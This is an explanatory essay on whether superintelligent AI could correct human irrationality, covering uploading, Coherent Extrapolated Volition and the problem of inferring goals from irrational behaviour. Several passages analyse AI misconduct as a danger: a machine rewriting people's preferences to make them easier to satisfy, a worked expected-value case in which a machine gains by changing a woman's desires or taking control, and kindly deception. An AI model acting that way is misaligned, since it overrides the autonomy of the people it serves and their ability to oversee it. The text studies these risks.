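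Uploading would mean scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. Nobody has done this with a human brain. In 2024 scientists published a map of all the connections in an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that storing one byte for each connection in a human brain would take about 100 terabytes. That would fit on a handful of large hard drives, so storage is not the main obstacle. But a map of connections does not show how each connection behaves or how it changes as the person learns.

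If these technologies matured, they would probably remove errors caused by too little speed or memory. An accountant with a computer in her head could recall every share price since 1990, but an engineer might also have to change how she feels about losses before she would sell a share that had fallen.

A small experiment suggests that this could work, up to a point. In 2005 Baba Shiv and colleagues gave people $20 and offered them 20 bets on a coin toss. Each bet cost $1 and paid back either $2.50 or nothing, for an average gain of 25 cents, so a player who wanted money should have taken every bet. Healthy players bet in about 58% of rounds. People with damage to parts of the brain involved in emotion bet in about 84% and finished with more money. But people with such injuries often make ruinous decisions in ordinary life. An operation that removed the accountant's dread of loss might lead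 her to sell these shares but then make a much worse decision.

The same technology could also make people less rational. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a religious believer who alters his own brain so that he finds it much harder to change his mind and never wants to undo the alteration. He might do the same to his children. With a superintelligence's help, he would have made it impossible for evidence to change his belief, just as it is for someone who gives God's existence a probability of exactly zero.

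Muehlhauser and Helm describe a different danger, that a machine could cure irrationality by changing what people want. If its goal is to satisfy as many human desires as possible, rewriting people's preferences may be easier than satisfying them, because those preferences are inconsistent and conflict. The machine could alter everyone to want only to lie quietly on the ground. These people would have consistent preferences and act on them perfectly, so they would meet most definitions of instrumental rationality. Almost nobody today would call this a cure, but we can't use that standard alone to distinguish improving a person from giving her easier goals.

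### Whether the patient survives the cure

Large changes to a mind also raise the question of whether the person who results is the same one who was irrational. Vinge worried about this for minds that keep growing. Uploading makes the problem worse, because a copy need not replace the original. If a hospital scanned the accountant's brain without harming it and corrected the copy's reasoning, the copy might decide at once to sell the shares, but the accountant herself would still own them and still make excuses for keeping them.

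MacAskill and Moorhouse raise a similar puzzle about digital beings, which might branch into several copies or restart from an earlier saved version with their memories intact. It is unclear what would count as death for such a being, or what would count as curing it if the uncured version remained in storage.

Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time. John Locke thought it depended on memory. Derek Parfit argued that psychological connections come in degrees, and that whether enough of them survive can matter more than whether the later person is the same person. On his view, a series of small changes could add up to something like a replacement. If a woman's outlook could be measured, and each change preserved 95% of what remained of it, fifty changes would leave about 8% of the original.

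This objection has limits. A woman of forty differs enormously from the child she was at four, but nobody says that the child died. Learning statistics at university doesn't turn a student into somebody else. A machine could probably correct errors of method, and perhaps some lapses of self-control, while leaving a person's memories, affections and aims much as they were. The objection is stronger when the change is as large as Kurzweil's billionfold increase in intelligence, or when the machine changes what people care about.

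One possible test is whether the person would have welcomed the change beforehand. It works for the man who wants to stop watching television late at night, but not for the accountant, who would refuse the treatment because of the fault it was meant to correct.

### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a superintelligence should act on what people would want under better conditions, so that neither their present mistakes nor the programmers' moral opinions would determine the future. In his basic example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's *decision* is to take box A, but in another sense he wants box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls this second kind of wanting Fred's *volition*.

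Applied to all of humanity, the procedure would go roughly like this:

1. The machine builds a detailed model of each person's mind.
2. It works out how that person's wishes would change "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It also takes account of how people would influence one another as they matured.
3. It looks for strong agreement among the resulting wishes.
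4. It acts where they agree, and leaves options open where they conflict or where it can't predict them.
5. It asks what procedure these improved people would have wanted, and may replace the original procedure with that one.

The second step covers more than factual mistakes. Suppose Fred plans to murder Steve. He says that Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. If Fred would be horrified by the plan once his hatred faded, Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition. Similarly, the accountant might want to sell if she stopped making excuses.

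Yudkowsky used three measures of how much to trust such a conclusion. *Spread* is how unpredictable the person's improved wishes are. *Muddle* is how much they contradict each other, as when someone would complain whether or not he got a banana. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the conclusion to the person as he is now. Fred would accept the point about the boxes at once, but a wish he might form after a thousand years of growth could mean nothing to him today.

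The machine should therefore prevent things much more readily than it brings them about. Yudkowsky imagined that our remote future selves have an 80% chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thought this would be a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, he wanted the attempt to fail visibly and safely.

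Extrapolation would leave present people as irrational as before, at least at first. Yudkowsky preferred that the machine give humanity "a breathing space to grow up", and that people vote directly on their future once their decisions matched their volitions. He also thought the machine might harm people by arguing with them or displaying its reasoning, because they should develop their own philosophies instead of asking a machine for the answers. Premise 5 would then depend on whether people became wiser during the breathing space, and they would have to do much of that work themselves.

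### Whether improved people would agree

Yudkowsky's proposal depends on people's wishes being "coherent", meaning that they converge enough to act on. He did not claim to know that they would. He considered the possibility that only 20% of people care about fairness, even after extrapolation. The other 80% might then vote to let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them, or to exclude the 20% from the process. He called this "a real possibility", and did not want the programmers to rule it out by building in their own values. His remaining safeguard was that somebody might switch the machine off before it acted.

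Better information would settle some disputes. If two neighbours disagree about a new road only because one thinks it will reduce traffic and the other doesn't, a reliable forecast might end the argument. But if one wants a quiet village and the other wants customers for his shop, both could accept the forecast and still disagree about the road.

Moral philosophers still disagree despite their knowledge and long reflection. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed philosophers in 2020, they split roughly evenly among the three main approaches to ethics, which emphasize consequences, duties and virtues. This is only weak evidence about superhuman thinkers, since philosophers have ordinary human limitations and may enjoy disagreeing. But it suggests that the claim that superhuman thinkers would agree about ethics needs an argument.

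Several recent papers reject the hope that people's wishes would converge, or decline to rely on it. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) discusses a story in which religious fundamentalists and an atheist accept each other's arguments and discover a shared volition. It argues that searching for a hidden goal common to all humanity is not a useful way to think about AI. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) objects to the assumption that people's idealized wishes are truer than their present ones, and favors building institutions that help people live with deep disagreement. *Positive Alignment* (2026) also does not assume that human flourishing leads to a single coherent endpoint.

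These papers show that Yudkowsky's assumption is optional, not that it is false. Learning to live with disagreement also doesn't help when one decision has to apply to everyone, such as whether to ban a weapon. Somebody then has to combine people's wishes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that this is difficult even within one life, because a person may be unable to compare two options or may want different things at different ages. Clearer rankings would not have helped the directors who voted in circles over Cardiff, Leeds and Bristol, because each already had a clear one.

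Even one person's improved wishes may depend on how the machine improves them. A woman might be unsure whether to eat meat. If the machine imagines her first spending a year in a slaughterhouse, she may become a vegetarian and later find every argument for eating meat repellent. If it imagines her first spending a year on a small farm among people she admires, she may conclude that eating animals is part of a good life. Both versions of her know more than she does now. They might agree if each learned what the other knows, but which experience came first could still affect their conclusions, as it does for real people.

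Yudkowsky acknowledged that different versions of Fred would probably design different AIs, and that different starting procedures might lead to different final AIs, each best by its own standard. He thought this was acceptable as long as people ended up somewhere good, but anyone who would have preferred one of the other outcomes might find it much less acceptable.

The idealized people might also want something that present people would call a betrayal. *Position* (2026) gives the example of kindly deception. If improved humans would prefer to hold some comforting illusions, a machine that followed their volition would deceive them. Getting what they wanted would make people less rational, the opposite of what the cure argument promises. The paper would forbid this by setting minimum standards of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that even improved wishes could not override,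 on the grounds that almost any goal requires them. These standards would protect people's grasp of the facts, but present people would still be making a value judgement by putting honesty above everyone's improved wishes.

### Telling goals from mistakes

A machine has to learn what people want now before it can improve on those wants. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) notes that behaviour is incomplete evidence of what people want, and that their wishes may change while the machine is learning them. Inferring wishes from behaviour is hardest when people make mistakes, because their actions then reflect both their goals and the errors they made in pursuing them.

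Take a woman on a diet who eats a slice of cake at a party. At least four accounts fit what she did:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Cake | Sensibly |
| Health | With too little self-control when cake is near |
| To avoid cake at all costs | By always doing the opposite of what would serve her goal |
| Nothing | By habit, without any goal |

The last two sound absurd, but they predict the slice of cake as well as the others do. One might hope that more observation would rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that it can't, even if the machine can predict everything a person would do in every situation. They split behaviour into two parts:

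behaviour = planner(goal)

The planner is everything that turns a goal into action, including the person's biases. For any behaviour and any goal, some planner would turn that goal into that behaviour. If the woman also buys running shoes and reads diet books, one can say that she wants health, or equally that she wants cake and wants her friends to think she cares about her health.

Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a goal and a planner, and found that the rule does not help. If it takes a program of a million bits to reproduce everything the woman does, no complete account of her can be much shorter, because it must reproduce the same behaviour. The account in which she wants nothing is hardly any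 longer, because it contains her behaviour and little else. Reversing both the goal and the planner in a correct account also adds almost nothing to its length, and the behaviour stays the same because the two reversals cancel out, like two minus signs. The machine then has two about equally simple theories, one in which she loves her children and one in which she hates them and is hopeless at harming them.

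The account that most people would call true is probably longer than these, because it has to list her particular biases and how strong each one is. It would have to include details such as the experimental finding that an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true account is longer, but they don't prove it. The reversed account causes trouble even if they are wrong about this.

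Greater intelligence does not remove the difficulty, since the proof already assumes that the machine predicts people perfectly. What it needs is what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*: starting beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. For the woman at the party, the following might settle the matter:

- *Calm statements count.* If she says at breakfast that she wants to lose weight, the machine believes her. But people also say what they think others want to hear.
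- *Regret marks a mistake.* She wishes the next morning that she had refused the cake. But she might also regret refusing a slice at her daughter's wedding.
- *Plans outrank impulses.* If she throws away the biscuits in her kitchen so that she won't eat them later, the machine sides with the woman who threw them away. It has then taken one side of her against another.
- *People err in known circumstances.* The machine gives less weight to choices she makes when she is tired or hungry.

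A machine could also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand. Bob can beat her only with two particular cards, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants money and has calculated that Bob probably doesn't have those cards. Or she may be romantically interested in Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that he does have them. Whether she decided by calculating the odds or by reading Bob's confidence is therefore evidence of which motive she has. To get this evidence from a human brain, a machine would have to know which brain activity represents the cards and which represents Bob.

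People judge each other's goals and mistakes every day and often agree, so they must already share many normative assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a fairly small set of these would be enough for a machine. But in one experiment they cite, participants disagreed about which answer to a gambling problem was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A machine that took its assumptions from people would inherit such disputes and could not settle them by observing people more closely.

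Mistakes here could be dangerous, because a machine may gain by changing the person it serves. Suppose it is 99% sure that it knows the woman's real goal, but sees a 1% chance that what counts is whatever she ends up wanting. If it leaves her alone, she gets 10 units of what she wants either way. If it gives her a craving that is very easy to satisfy, she gets 9.95 units if her real goal is what counts and 100 if the craving is. The average is (0.99 × 9.95) + (0.01 × 100), or about 10.85, so the machine changes her. Armstrong and Mindermann add that if she is irrational, the machine has a reason to take control even when it is certain of her goal, since it could pursue the goal better than she does. They do not yet have a formal way to represent a person's claim to run her own life.

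### Judging a cure before having it

Someone has to choose the machine's normative assumptions, decide which alterations count as improvements, and set the rules for extrapolating people's wishes. They will have ordinary human biases, because no one will have been cured yet. This problem is a more general form of the circularity in Good's docility condition.

Yudkowsky answered that the first version need not be perfect, only good enough to work out what a better version would look like, which could then replace it. He also proposed a safety rule that people should trust nothing until they see that it works better than they do. The rule is sensible where people can check the results, as with a weather-forecasting program. But to apply it to a machine meant to correct human values, they would have to recognize judgement better than their own.

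Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the future the machine would create and answer only yes or no. But he saw that the judge might reject a good future for bad reasons. Many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by interracial marriage if they had been shown the America of 2000, and he expected something about any good future to horrify people today as well. If so, the judge's horror would not prove that the machine had gone wrong. The judge's approval would also be weak evidence that the future was good if the machine was skilled at producing futures that looked attractive.

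Imperfect tools can sometimes make better ones. In the nineteenth century, engineers made very flat metal plates without a flat plate to copy. They ground three plates against each other in turn until every pair fit. Two plates were not enough, because a bulging plate can fit a hollow one perfectly, but three plates can all fit each other only if they are flat. People with different biases can correct one another in a similar way, as a pessimist and an optimist might when estimating the cost of a bridge. This works less well for a bias that nearly everyone shares, such as the habit of thinking oneself less biased than others, because comparing people would not reveal it.

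People could also put off the hardest decisions until better judgement was available. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask which problems can wait for a superintelligence that shares human aims, and argue that many can't. The table gives some of their examples.

| Decision | Can it wait? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| How much to spend on searching for drugs by hand | Largely | AI may soon find them much faster |
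| How to govern technology that reshapes people's preferences | Probably | It is likely to arrive late in an intelligence explosion |
| How to stop a small group from seizing power with AI | No | The group could succeed before superintelligence exists, and would then control it |
| What rules to set for autonomous weapons | No | Countries are setting precedents now |
| Who should hold power when superintelligence arrives | No | Leaders often stay in office for years |

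Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will have the advantage. Two rival countries might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of getting all of them, because the first fifth is worth much more to them than the last. They could both sign a treaty to share before either built a superintelligence, but a country that had already built one would have little reason to sign.

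People can therefore probably postpone deciding whether to alter human minds, which is fortunate because that decision is among the hardest to judge in advance. But they can't put off deciding who controls the most capable machines and what those machines are for, and these choices will affect whether anyone offers a cure, and to whom. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that leaders may be slow to use good advice, or may follow only the advice that already appeals to them. They suggest giving officials early access to capable AI so they have time to learn when to trust it, and setting standards for whether AI advisers challenge their users or agree with them.

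Governments could also create more time. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now, so that people could first decide, with superintelligent help, how to share out the stars. A similar pause on altering human preferences might be worthwhile. But a pause needs the consent of those who would gain most by going first, and they would have to give it before any machine had improved their judgement.
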